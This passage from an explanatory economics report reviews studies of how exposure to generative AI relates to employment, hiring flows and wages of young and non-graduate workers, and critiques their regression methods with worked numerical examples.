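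The estimates for older workers without degrees are also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the under-30s is 6.7 log points lower than the one for the 30-to-49s, with a standard error of about 3.5 if the two estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right. It is therefore too early to conclude that experience protects people without degrees.

Part-time work has declined more than full-time work. Among all workers, part-time employment fell by 7.34 log points per standard deviation (standard error 2.51), while full-time employment fell by 0.87 (1.43). Among under-30s without degrees, the declines were 15.67 (4.76) for part-time and 9.35 (3.10) for full-time. Low-skill jobs are often part-time, so a study of only full-time workers could miss some of the largest changes.

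### Workers without degrees are not the same as low-skill jobs

Dominski, Boes and Lee group workers by age and education rather than jobs by Job Zone. An occupation can employ fewer people without degrees while its total employment stays the same. Suppose an employer has ten secretaries, eight of them without a degree. If two of the eight leave and graduates replace them, employment falls by a quarter in the regression for workers without degrees and does not change in the regression for all workers.

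Full-time employment in exposed low-skill occupations seems to have shifted towards graduates and away from workers under 30. One standard deviation more exposure is associated with a rise of 1.76 percentage points (standard error 0.35) in the share of full-time workers who have a degree and a fall of 1.59 points (0.36) in the share under 30. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 also grew faster in exposed occupations. In the placebo years, the corresponding rise in the graduate share was smaller, at 0.53 points, so part of the shift may have started before generative AI.

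People without degrees also hold many jobs that take years of preparation. The researchers' list of exposed occupations that lost young workers without degrees includes construction managers and software developers. The −9.80 estimate therefore describes a group of workers spread across the economy, and the estimate for jobs in Zones 1 and 2 could be larger or smaller.

### Which occupations produce the estimate

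A regression slope is a sum of contributions from individual occupations, so we can calculate which jobs contribute most to it. For the invented occupations in the earlier examples, suppose employment grew by 6 percent among cleaners and 2 percent among cashiers, didn't change among office clerks and fell by 8 percent among call-centre agents. Average growth is then zero. Each occupation's contribution is its difference from average exposure times its employment growth, divided by 0.20, the sum of the squared exposure differences.

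| Occupation | Exposure minus average | Employment growth | Product | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | −0.3 | +6 | −1.8 | −9 |
| Cashiers | −0.1 | +2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Office clerks | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call-centre agents | +0.3 | −8 | −2.4 | −12 |
| Sum | | 0 | −4.4 | −22 |

The slope is −22 points per unit of exposure, and the loss of call-centre jobs accounts for a little over half of it. Growth in cleaning jobs accounts for another 41 percent, because growth in a low-exposure job makes the slope steeper. If cleaning employment had not grown, the slope would be −13.

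Dominski, Boes and Lee first remove the part of each occupation's exposure and employment change that workforce composition predicts, and then do this calculation. For all workers under 30, the estimate is −8.20 log points (standard error 1.92). Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of this estimate, and growth in low-exposure comparison jobs accounts for about two fifths.

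If cleaning and kitchen jobs would have grown just as fast without AI, their growth is a fair benchmark, and exposed jobs have fallen short of it. If they grew for reasons that didn't apply to office jobs, such as a late recovery from the pandemic, up to two fifths of the estimate could be unrelated to AI.

The number of customer service representatives under 30 was 946,000 in the first half of 2023 and fell by 26 log points, or about 23 percent, by the first half of 2026. Most of these workers had no degree, and the number without one fell by almost the same proportion. Among young people without degrees, employment also fell by about 18 percent in both secretarial and bookkeeping jobs. On average, employment for this group fell by 16.2 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 1.9 log points in the least exposed quarter.

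These changes are not adjusted for other causes. An earlier version of the study says that customer service employment may have been shrinking before ChatGPT because companies were moving the work abroad.

The pattern is different in shops and restaurants. The table breaks down the −9.80 for under-30s without degrees by the 22 major occupational groups and shows the most relevant ones.

| Occupational group | Share of young workers without degrees | Contribution (log points) | Share of the estimate |
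|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 14.5% | −2.65 | 27.1% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 3.0% | −1.54 | 15.8% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.5% | −0.69 | 7.1% |
| Personal care and service | 5.3% | −0.49 | 5.0% |
| Food preparation and serving | 13.2% | −0.43 | 4.4% |
| Healthcare support | 3.8% | −0.38 | 3.9% |
| Production | 7.2% | −0.03 | 0.3% |
| Sales | 12.3% | −0.02 | 0.2% |
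| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 4.2% | +0.03 | −0.3% |

Sales occupations employ almost as many young workers without degrees as office occupations do, and their average exposure rose by about as much (37.6 points against 38.0). But they contribute almost nothing to the estimate, so employment in sales jobs did not follow the same pattern as in office jobs. Either employment in the more exposed sales jobs held up, or losses in some offset gains in others.

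Healthcare practitioners and technicians account for a share of the estimate five times their share of workers. Many of these jobs require a certificate or a licence, so they fall outside Zones 1 and 2. With farming added, the other eight groups in the table employ about 70 percent of young workers without degrees but account for about 48 percent of the estimate. This is a rough way to pick out low-skill work, since each group includes some jobs that take longer to learn, but it suggests that about half of the headline figure for young people without degrees comes from outside low-skill jobs.

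The result for the under-30s doesn't depend on any single group, since the estimate stays between −8.96 and −6.23 when the researchers leave out one group at a time. With a separate effect for each major group in each quarter, the estimate is −9.72, and the standard error rises from 1.92 to 3.27. Since the estimate doesn't shrink, the decline isn't simply a difference between offices and manual work. These checks also include graduates, however.

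### Fewer people getting in

If employers were dismissing large numbers of exposed workers, unemployment should have risen most in exposed occupations. Among under-30s without degrees, it rose by 0.54 percentage points less per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 0.40). For all workers, the estimate is +0.16 points (0.12). Averaging over six months instead of one quarter raises it to +0.29 (0.13), which is statistically significant but small.

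This is partly because the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Someone who last worked as a waiter, and who would have become a call-centre agent in 2022 but can't find an opening in 2026, counts as an unemployed waiter. Someone who has never worked has no occupation. A fall in hiring can therefore shrink an occupation without raising its unemployment rate.

Dominski, Boes and Lee test this by linking each person's answers from one month to the next. Each figure in the table is a three-year change in monthly flows, per 100 workers who were in the occupation at the start, for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

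| Under-30s without a degree | Change in monthly flow | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Entered from unemployment or from outside the labour force | −1.04 | 0.42 |
| Entered from another occupation | −0.42 | 0.45 |
| All entrants | −1.45 | 0.63 |
| Left for unemployment or to leave the labour force | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Left for another occupation | +0.38 | 0.48 |
| All exits | −0.77 | 0.61 |

Fewer young people without degrees are entering exposed occupations, and most of the decline is among people who weren't working the month before. In the placebo years, the change in entrants is close to zero (0.09, with a standard error of 0.51). Fewer people are also moving from exposed occupations into unemployment or out of the labour force. This pattern fits a hiring slowdown much better than a wave of layoffs.

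Data on workers entering and leaving these jobs are too noisy to explain the size of the decline. The change in entrants minus exits is −0.83 per 100 workers per month, with a standard error of 0.69. Over 36 months, that would add up to a loss of about 30 workers in every 100, roughly three times the fall in the CPS headcounts. Data on moves between occupations are especially unreliable, since about 7 percent of people employed in two consecutive months have a different occupation code in the second. Among those who report the same employer, the share is 2 percent, and much of that is probably error in recording the job.

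The timing of the losses offers little support for the idea that the newest AI caused them. In the researchers' alternative model, with occupation and quarter effects, the coefficient for workers without degrees is −2.25 (1.72) before January 2025, when they say reasoning models came into wide use, and it shifts by only −0.65 (0.94) afterwards. If better AI were causing the losses, one might expect a sharper change, though employers could also be responding to older tools with a delay.

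### What changed since the first version

The study's first version, from July 2025, reached a more alarming conclusion about workers overall. Dominski and Lee compared October 2022 to March 2023 with October 2024 to March 2025, using exposure scores from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model separately. Ten points more exposure was associated with 5.6 percent lower employment using the OpenAI scores (standard error 2.0) and 8.5 percent lower using the Anthropic scores (1.9). Unemployment was higher by 0.64 and 0.68 percentage points, respectively.

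Per standard deviation of those scores, the earlier employment estimates are about −3.5 and −5.3 log points over two years, compared with a current estimate of −1.89 over three. The unemployment effect has also shrunk, from about 0.4 points to 0.16. Working hours in more exposed jobs were falling and are now rising slightly.

The 2025 estimates depended on the regression's controls. With no controls, the coefficients were close to zero, at about −0.7 log points for a ten-point increase in exposure. They became large only after the researchers controlled for the composition of each occupation's workforce, and larger still when they added measures of its tasks. The fall in employment therefore appears when comparing occupations with similar workers and tasks, but not in the raw figures.

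That version also shows how misleading one slope can be for manual jobs, because a regression that combines manual and clerical jobs averages two relationships that ran in opposite directions. In the quarter of occupations with the most varied physical work, ten points more exposure on the OpenAI scores went with 10.1 percent more employment, while in the other occupations it went with 6.8 percent less. On the Anthropic scores, the figures were 7.5 percent more and 9.5 percent less. These results don't show that AI creates manual jobs. Exposure differs little among the manual occupations, so the slope may reflect other differences between, say, delivery drivers and roofers.

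The reasons for the smaller estimate are hard to identify because the researchers changed the period, exposure scores and controls between versions. The findings by age also changed. In 2025, the associations were stronger among workers under 30 and over 50. In the latest data, the estimate for 50-to-64-year-olds without degrees is the weakest of the three age groups.

### Payroll records

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also finds little change in total employment and a shortfall among young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In data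 to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent.

As with the CPS estimate, growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for much of the gap. If those jobs had stayed at their 2022 level, the gap would be 11 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also trace the gap mainly to reduced hiring and find no comparable gap among experienced workers. Their agreement with the CPS on both points is useful because they use employers' records, while the CPS is a household survey.

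However, the payroll sample is not well suited to studying low-skill work. It leaves out part-time workers, includes too few workers from shops and restaurants, and over-represents exposed occupations. The gap is also larger in these records than in national surveys, and it shrinks when the researchers control for the education that occupations require. Many of the young people behind the 19 percent figure are software developers and other graduates.

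The most relevant evidence is a separate analysis of occupations in which few workers have degrees. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment in the more and less exposed of these occupations diverged for workers up to about age 40, not only for the youngest. Experience seemed to offer less protection than in graduate occupations. The CPS estimate for 30- to 49-year-olds without degrees, −3.08, is consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it.

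Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split occupations by how people use Claude in them. Youth employment falls where people mostly hand tasks over to the model and is flat or rising where they mostly work with it. Because the split is by occupation, a call-centre agent whose employer automates routine calls would have the same score as one who uses AI to draft replies, even though the pattern would suggest that the first is at greater risk.

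### Men and women without degrees

A single estimate for workers without degrees can hide differences between men and women. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, compares CPS employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations for AI exposure on a scale from 0 to 3.5. Men's employment fell by an estimated 4.9 percent in occupations with a score of 0 and rose by an estimated 17.8 percent in those with a score of 3.5. The estimated changes for women were −0.1 percent and +0.5 percent, respectively.

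*Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) reports Pew's estimates, by education level, of the change in employment for each additional point of AI exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure for graduates is statistically significant. Among people with at most a high school diploma, the slopes for men and women are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, so a regression that pooled equal numbers of each could easily show no relationship.

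The difference between men and women probably has more to do with the jobs they hold than with the workers themselves. Adkins notes that women without degrees are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, while men without degrees are concentrated in driving, construction and moving freight. Few of these men work in highly exposed jobs, so the gains for men in those jobs affect a small group. The losses affect a much larger share of women without degrees. The losses among women also match the CPS decomposition, in which office support is the largest source of the decline.

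Pew's base period makes it hard to link either result to AI. Almost three years, including the pandemic, passed between the end of 2019 and the release of ChatGPT. Leaving those years out of the data doesn't remove the changes that happened during them. If companies closed reception desks in 2020 and never reopened them, the lost jobs would appear in the estimate for women. Pew makes no causal claim, and its result can't be compared directly with that of Dominski, Boes and Lee, who start in 2023 and use a different exposure scale.

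### Job adverts and studies that find little

Job adverts can fall before headcounts do, because employers can stop advertising before they have fewer workers. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank study, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) analysed 285 million American adverts from 2018 to mid-2025. After ChatGPT's release, adverts fell on average by 12 percent more in occupations where AI is more likely to replace workers than in those where it is less likely to, allowing for overall exposure to AI. The gap was 18 percent for jobs that didn't require an advanced degree, 20 percent for those that didn't require much experience and 40 percent in administrative support.

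The last figure is consistent with the CPS result for office work. But "no advanced degree" covers far more than Zones 1 and 2, and adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI can lead employers to post more adverts that they are less serious about filling. In Britain, the apparent fall in adverts for exposed jobs disappeared once Henseke and colleagues allowed for remote work.

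Massenkoff and McCrory's 2026 study for Anthropic, which uses their observed-exposure measure, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find signs of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds. The most exposed workers have more education and higher pay than average, so these results are mostly about higher-skill jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had effects close to zero on hours and earnings.

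Edlich and Slok also found no detectable effect on employment in 321 American occupations between 2015 and 2025, although they reported lower wage growth in exposed jobs. Their exposure cut-off of 0.5 puts most low-skill jobs in the comparison group, including any clerical job that scores just below it. If AI also reduced employment in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be too small.

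## What has happened to hourly wages in low-skill jobs exposed to AI?

Fewer young people without degrees are entering office and call-centre jobs, but economic theory doesn't guarantee that pay in those jobs has fallen too. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that a technology's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Their evidence, as summarised by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, is that automation raised wages in jobs that lost simple tasks and lowered them in jobs that lost expert ones. Employment can move in the opposite direction to wages, because more people can do a job that takes less expertise.

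Suppose half of a call-centre agent's calls are password resets, which almost anyone could handle for $16 an hour, and half are billing disputes, which take enough judgement to be worth $26. An employer who needs one person to do both pays about $21. If a chatbot takes over the resets, leaving only the disputes, pay rises towards $26, but fewer applicants are good enough and the employer needs fewer agents. If the software instead tells agents how to settle each dispute, pay falls towards $16 because almost anyone can do the whole job.

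Pay and openings in an exposed job can move in opposite directions. A single OLS coefficient averages over jobs where pay rose and jobs where it fell, so it can be close to zero even if AI has changed pay in most of them. In jobs that already pay close to the minimum wage, pay can't fall much, so weaker demand would mostly reduce hiring or hours.

### Lower pay in office industries

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay has grown more slowly in exposed jobs. They followed median hourly wages from the OEWS, adjusted for inflation, in 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. They measured exposure with the Eloundou score and ran this regression:

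log hourly wage = occupation-in-industry effect + industry-by-year effect + β × exposure + θ × suitability for remote work + error

The analysis is an event study with 2022 as the reference year. It includes industry-by-year effects, so it compares jobs, such as clerks and cleaners, within the same industry and year.

More and less exposed jobs followed similar paths before 2022. After that, β fell to −0.114 in 2024 and −0.083 in 2025. The 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure are about 0.6 apart, so the 2025 coefficient implies the following gap:

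pay gap = e^(−0.083 × 0.6) − 1 = −4.9 percent

Employment in the exposed jobs did not change detectably. The 4.9 percent is a difference in wage growth, so it doesn't mean that anyone took a pay cut. For example, a cleaner's real wage could have risen by 5 percent while a clerk's stayed the same.

The wage gap depends heavily on how Azar and colleagues weight the jobs. Besides employment, they use a weight based on how common a job's exposure score is overall compared with how common it is among similar jobs. Jobs with unusual scores for their kind count for more, which makes exposure less closely tied to remote work and to broad occupation and industry. The percentages below are for a 0.6 difference in exposure in every version of the regression.

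| Version | Coefficient after 2022 | Implied pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.078 | −4.6% |
| Balancing weights from a different model | −0.116 | −6.8% |
| No balancing weights | −0.021 | −1.3% |
| Broader occupational groups | −0.041 | −2.4% |
| No control for remote work | −0.094 | −5.5% |

All five estimates are negative, but the main one shrinks by almost three quarters without the balancing weights. The standard errors may also be too small. Azar and colleagues cluster them by three-digit industry, although exposure varies by occupation, and the sectors they study contain only about 18 such industries. The timing is also odd, because the gap was larger in 2024 than in 2025, even though only half of the survey answers pooled in the 2024 release came after ChatGPT launched.

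The sample covers information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management, and administrative and support services, so it leaves out shops, restaurants, hotels and hospitals, which employ many low-skill workers. The administrative and support sector includes contract call centres, cleaning contractors and security firms, but the OEWS estimate pools it with the other five sectors.

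Azar and colleagues studied pay at hiring using Revelio, a database built largely from online professional profiles, and compared jobs within the same firm and year. By 2026, starting pay had fallen by 10.8 percent at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th, and advertised pay by 8.7 percent. Revelio estimates starting pay with its own model, which combines adverts, salary websites, visa applications and the CPS, so the advertised wages are a useful check. In administrative and support services, the sector with the most low-skill work, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant. Cleaners and security guards seldom have online professional profiles, so Revelio probably misses many of them.

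By 2026, starting pay had fallen 7.5 percent in junior positions, 3.2 percent in mid-level positions and a statistically insignificant 1.8 percent in senior ones. "Junior" refers to rank within a firm, so it can include a newly hired financial analyst. The decline was largest among junior workers over 40, who may be more likely than a 24-year-old to be in clerical jobs with no path to promotion. This only hints at what happened in low-skill work, because the study doesn't separate junior positions by the preparation they need.

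The overall decline of 10.8 percent is larger than the decline at any of the three ranks. This can happen if exposed jobs also shifted towards junior positions, which pay less. Azar and colleagues show that the gender, race, education and experience of new workers explain little of the decline, but those checks don't hold rank fixed. The estimates by rank also use their own weights, which could account for some of the difference.

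Azar and colleagues explain falling pay without job losses by a lack of other offers. In exposed jobs, the share of workers who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent, while the share who left for a long spell without work barely changed. Workers with fewer places to go have less power to ask for a raise. To illustrate how much this could matter, the researchers use a standard formula from research on employers' power over wages:

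gap between what a worker produces and what the worker earns = 1 ÷ (2 × responsiveness of departures to pay)

In the most exposed fifth of the data, 1 percent higher pay was associated with about 5.2 percent fewer departures before ChatGPT and 2.9 percent fewer afterwards. This implies that the gap between the value workers produce and their pay rose from about 10 percent of pay to about 17 percent. The calculation assumes that employers set wages purely by how easily workers leave, and the researchers present it as an illustration, not an estimate of lost pay.

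### The 10.7 and 24.3 percent losses

Apollo's report on the American labour market gives much larger estimates for low-paid work. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI exposure reduced pay growth by 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and by 24.3 percent in service occupations. Apollo is an investment firm and discloses that it may hold or trade securities, but the main reasons to doubt the estimates are in the report's tables. The regression is the basic two-way fixed effects model, applied to the logarithm of real average annual pay in the OEWS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally calculates annual pay by multiplying the average hourly wage by 2,080 hours, so this measure doesn't capture changes in working hours.

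According to the text, exposure equals 1 for occupations that score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure and 0 for the rest. The average score is 0.17, and only 11 of the 321 occupations reach 0.5. They include customer service representatives (0.70) and data entry keyers (0.67), but also computer programmers, database architects and financial analysts. Medical transcriptionists (0.64) are the only service occupation above the cut-off, and concierges are next at 0.19. No blue-collar occupation scores above 0.12.

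With that cut-off, the exposure variable would be zero for every blue-collar occupation in every year, so OLS couldn't estimate its coefficient. But the table reports coefficients of 2.02 for blue-collar employment and −0.38 for blue-collar pay. The regressions must have used a different exposure variable, most likely the score itself, which also appears in Edlich and Slok's printed equation.

Edlich and Slok report an overall wage loss of 6.7 percent with an exposure cut-off of 0.5, but only 1.9 percent with 0.4 and 1.7 percent with 0.6. The exposed groups at 0.5 and 0.6 differ by just four occupations: database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. All three figures can be right only if pay in those four fell by about 15 percent relative to other jobs, but the appendix shows that their real pay fell by 0.2 to 5.4 percent from 2022 to 2024.

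If the regressions used the exposure score, 24.3 percent is the wage loss for a service job that goes from no exposure to complete exposure. For a more realistic difference of 0.1 in the score, the loss would be about 2.4 percent. The coefficient is in log points, and a fall of 24.3 log points is about 22 percent.

The blue-collar employment coefficient of 2.02 log units implies that a fully exposed blue-collar occupation would employ about 7.5 times as many people. This is misleading because no job in the group scores above 0.12. The standard error is 1.39, so the estimate is also compatible with no effect. Employment of passenger attendants, one of the two highest-scoring blue-collar jobs, rose by 92 percent between 2022 and 2024, and a single recovering occupation at the edge of the exposure range can change the slope of the regression line.

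The service estimate has the same weakness. By the scores in the appendix, medical transcriptionists account for almost nine-tenths of the variation in exposure among service occupations. The 24.3 percent estimate therefore essentially compares transcriptionists with the other service occupations, whether the regression used the cut-off or the score. Transcriptionists' real pay fell by 1.5 percent from 2022 to 2024, while real pay in the other service occupations rose by about 2 percent on average. The regression compares 2023–2025 with the average of 2015–2022, so any earlier fall in transcriptionists' pay also affects the estimate.

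Edlich and Slok name waiters and childcare workers as examples of service occupations, but neither is in the appendix that lists the 321 matched jobs. Cooks, dishwashers, janitors and home care aides are missing too, so the result provides little evidence about most service work.

The lowest-paid quarter has 559 observations, or about 51 occupations over eleven years, compared with 1,190 observations in the highest-paid quarter. The report doesn't list the occupations in the lowest-paid quarter, but most of the eleven highly exposed occupations pay far too much to be in it, so it probably includes no more than three or four of them.

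Clustered standard errors are misleading when so few occupations are exposed. They are calculated from the residuals, the distances between the data and the fitted values. If a group has only one exposed occupation, OLS sets the exposure coefficient to match that occupation's change in pay exactly. The occupation's residuals then sum to zero, so the formula leaves out any part chance played in the change.

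In Edlich and Slok's data, the change in real pay from 2022 to 2024 has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across occupations. With one exposed occupation and 21 others, the standard errors would be:

actual standard error = √(6² + 6² ÷ 21) = 6.1 points

clustered standard error ≈ √(6² ÷ 21) = 1.3 points

A gap of 5 points would look highly significant with the clustered figure, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time. Using the exposure score instead of a cut-off hardly helps in the service group, because the regression line has to pass close to the transcriptionists either way.

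The appendix also allows a simpler check. The table lists thirteen familiar jobs that need little preparation, with their scores on Anthropic's measure and the changes from 2022 to 2024.

| Occupation | Exposure | Change in employment | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| General office clerks | 0.45 | −0.3% | +3.0% |
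| Receptionists | 0.43 | −4.6% | +3.6% |
| Switchboard operators | 0.39 | −24.7% | +5.4% |
| Retail salespersons | 0.32 | +4.4% | −0.4% |
| Telemarketers | 0.29 | −31.2% | +0.8% |
| Hotel desk clerks | 0.17 | +7.5% | +6.8% |
| Cashiers | 0.08 | −4.5% | +3.1% |
| Restaurant hosts | 0.07 | +6.7% | +5.1% |
| Construction labourers | 0.03 | +4.4% | +3.0% |
| Bank tellers | 0.02 | −3.7% | +3.6% |
| Farmworkers | 0.02 | −7.9% | +2.8% |

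An OLS line through the thirteen pay changes has a slope of −1.3 points per unit of exposure, with a standard error of 2.3, so the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of jobs is also only illustrative. But real pay rose by 2.6 and 3.2 percent in the two most exposed jobs, compared with an average of 0.4 percent across all 321 occupations, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in low-skill pay.

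Many switchboard operator and data entry jobs disappeared while pay in those occupations rose, as Autor and Thompson's account would predict if technology took over the simplest work. But the figures could look the same even if no operator or keyer got a better raise than before.

### Average pay depends on who is left

An occupation's average pay can change when the makeup of its workforce changes, which is called a composition effect. Suppose a call centre has 40 agents under 30 who earn $18 an hour and 60 older agents who earn $23, for an average of $21. If 20 of the younger agents leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises 3.6 percent to $21.75, although every remaining agent earns the same as before.

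In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee report an increase that may be partly of this kind. Average real hourly earnings rose by 1.94 log points (standard error 0.80) over three years for each additional standard deviation in the rise in exposure.

They also ran a regression on individual workers that controls for their characteristics. The increase disappeared, with an estimate of −0.09 log points (0.64). They conclude that average pay rose because the mix of workers in exposed occupations had changed.

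The two numbers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because the regressions also differ in design. The 1.94 compares early 2023 with early 2026, while the individual regression uses every quarter in between, with occupation and quarter effects. When Dominski, Boes and Lee apply the individual regression's design to occupation averages, without controlling for worker traits, the estimate is −0.12 (0.73). So most of the drop comes from the change of design, and controlling for worker traits adds little.

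A change in the mix of workers probably still explains some of the rise in average pay, but perhaps not all of it. If graduates earned 40 percent more than their colleagues in the same occupation, and workers under 30 earned 25 percent less, the 1.76-point rise in the graduate share and the 1.59-point fall in the share under 30 would add roughly 0.7 and 0.4 log points to average pay, together a little over half of the estimated 1.94. The researchers describe the earnings result as the least robust of their five main estimates. It falls to 0.49 (0.60) when they average over six months instead of a quarter.

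For workers without a bachelor's degree, the estimate is 0.22 log points (1.06), and the other design gives 0.87 (1.03). Neither is distinguishable from zero. The group's real hourly earnings rose by about 2.5 log points on average across all occupations, and in the CPS data, they appear to have grown at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. The clear gains were among graduates, at 2.60 (1.25), and workers aged 30 to 49, at 3.12 (1.16).

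Controls for worker traits only cover what the survey records. If call centres stopped hiring beginners and kept their most reliable agents, average pay would rise even among workers of the same age, sex and education. A shift towards better-paid workers could also hide a fall in pay by offsetting a small cut for each type of worker.

In the ADP payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay. But their pay measure covers only full-time workers' base pay, so it would not change if a restaurant cut its waiters' shifts or a call centre stopped paying bonuses.

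Pay can stay stable while hiring falls, because employers rarely cut the wages of current employees and many set pay by grade across the whole company. If they need fewer clerks, leaving vacancies unfilled is easier than renegotiating everyone's wage.

### Schooling, high earners and a change in the survey

The October 2026 version of the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues points to a fall in pay that is larger for people with more education. It compares the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter, using hourly pay from about 656,000 CPS responses between 2018 and June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with 7.5 log points more pay in the most exposed group and 1.7 log points more in the least exposed group. The premium has since fallen by about 0.55 log points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed group, where it stayed the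 same.

For a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience, the estimated loss is 3.2 log points. The loss for workers with less schooling follows from the change in the premium:

change in pay = −3.2 + 0.55 × (16 − years of schooling)

For high-school graduates in exposed jobs, such as some bookkeepers and office supervisors, the estimated change in hourly wages is −1.0 log points, about a third of the loss for college graduates. Hardly any low-skill workers are in the exposed group, whose occupations average between 13 and 19 years of schooling. In the comparison group, 82 percent of workers are paid by the hour, compared with 26 percent in the exposed group.

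A check closer to low-skill work compares the least exposed quarter of occupations with the second-least exposed quarter. It shows a similar-sized fall in the schooling premium, but the gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT. In a regression limited to little-exposed jobs, an older trend could therefore look like an effect of AI.

The study also documents a change in the CPS that can distort pay comparisons. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau doesn't publish very high earnings. Until March 2023, it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week at that amount. Between then and March 2024, it phased in a new rule that replaces those figures with the average for the top 3 percent of earners, recalculated every month. The cap affects 11.5 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the least exposed, so the new rule raised recorded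 pay in exposed jobs even if nobody earned more. Levy Yeyati and colleagues use a method that relies only on these earnings being above a threshold.

In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 more in occupations with above-median AI exposure than in comparable, less exposed ones. That figure is in January 2010 dollars and equals about $130 in 2025 prices. Unemployment hardly changed. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in Claude conversations and used CPS earnings from January 2010 to August 2025. They compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT.

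Chen and colleagues mention the new recording rule but describe no correction for it. With the shares above, each extra $500 in the recorded value adds about $57 to average weekly pay in the most exposed occupations and $3.50 in the least exposed. A recorded value of about $4,100 a week would create the whole $130 gap. The shares come from the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, while Chen and colleagues split occupations at the median, so the value needed to produce their gap is probably higher. Still, the top 3 percent of earners could plausibly average that much, so the new rule may account for a good part of the result.

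Measuring raises in dollars also makes them look larger in well-paid jobs, where the same percentage raise is worth more. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the less exposed half. If the more exposed half earned 75 percent more at the start, both groups got about the same percentage raise. A regression on log earnings would then show little or no difference, but the study doesn't report one. It also doesn't give separate results for low-skill jobs, and weekly earnings can rise because people work longer hours, even if their hourly wages don't change.

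### Why the signs differ

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks because the CPS estimate is imprecise. Exposure rose about 3.4 standard deviations more for customer service representatives than for dishwashers. For workers without degrees, the estimate of 0.22 per standard deviation implies that the representatives' pay grew 0.7 log points more, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +8. That range includes the 4.9 percent loss that Azar and colleagues found between high and low exposure. The CPS results are therefore compatible with a moderate loss in call-centre pay but don't confirm one.

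Pay for new hires can also fall well before average pay does. Before ChatGPT, about 16 percent of workers in a typical job in the Revelio data left each year. If employers replaced all of them at starting wages 7.5 percent lower and gave everyone else the usual raise, average pay after a year would be only 1.2 percent lower than otherwise. That difference would be hard to detect in surveys and payrolls that cover all staff, but the cut would be immediately visible in a study of starting wages.

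Lower starting pay doesn't fully explain the OEWS result, because the OEWS covers existing staff as well as new hires. Even if 40 percent of workers had been replaced by mid-2025, the average 5.8 percent fall in starting pay since ChatGPT's release would have lowered overall pay by only about 2.3 percent, roughly half of the estimated 4.9 percent. Either people who kept their jobs also got smaller raises, or pay rose faster in the less exposed jobs for other reasons.

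The second explanation is especially plausible in these industries because their exposure scores cluster near zero and around 0.55, with far more around 0.55. In administrative and support services, the group near zero probably includes many cleaners and security guards, and pay at the bottom of the labour market has risen quickly since 2020. A regression with industry-by-year effects gives the same coefficient whether wage growth slowed for clerks or sped up for cleaners.

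## Can covariates separate AI from the other things that changed?

If clerks have had smaller raises than cleaners, AI may have held back clerks' pay, or a shortage of cleaners may have pushed up cleaners' pay. Researchers try to separate such explanations by adding covariates, which let them compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are otherwise alike. Some covariates do this, but others remove part of AI's effect or make AI appear to affect pay when it doesn't.

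### Which covariates help

Researchers should control for confounders, which are factors that affect the outcome and differ between more and less exposed jobs but aren't a result of AI. Minimum wages are an example, because a higher minimum raises the pay of cashiers and cleaners much more than that of call-centre agents. In the invented data for 2022 to 2025, pay grew by 20 percent for cleaners, 18 for cashiers, 14 for office clerks and 12 for call-centre agents, so the slope was −14 points per unit of exposure. Suppose higher minimum wages account for 6 points of the cleaners' raise and 4 points of the cashiers'. Without the higher minimum wages, pay would have grown by 14 percent for cleaners, cashiers and clerks and 12 percent for call-centre agents, and the slope would be −3.

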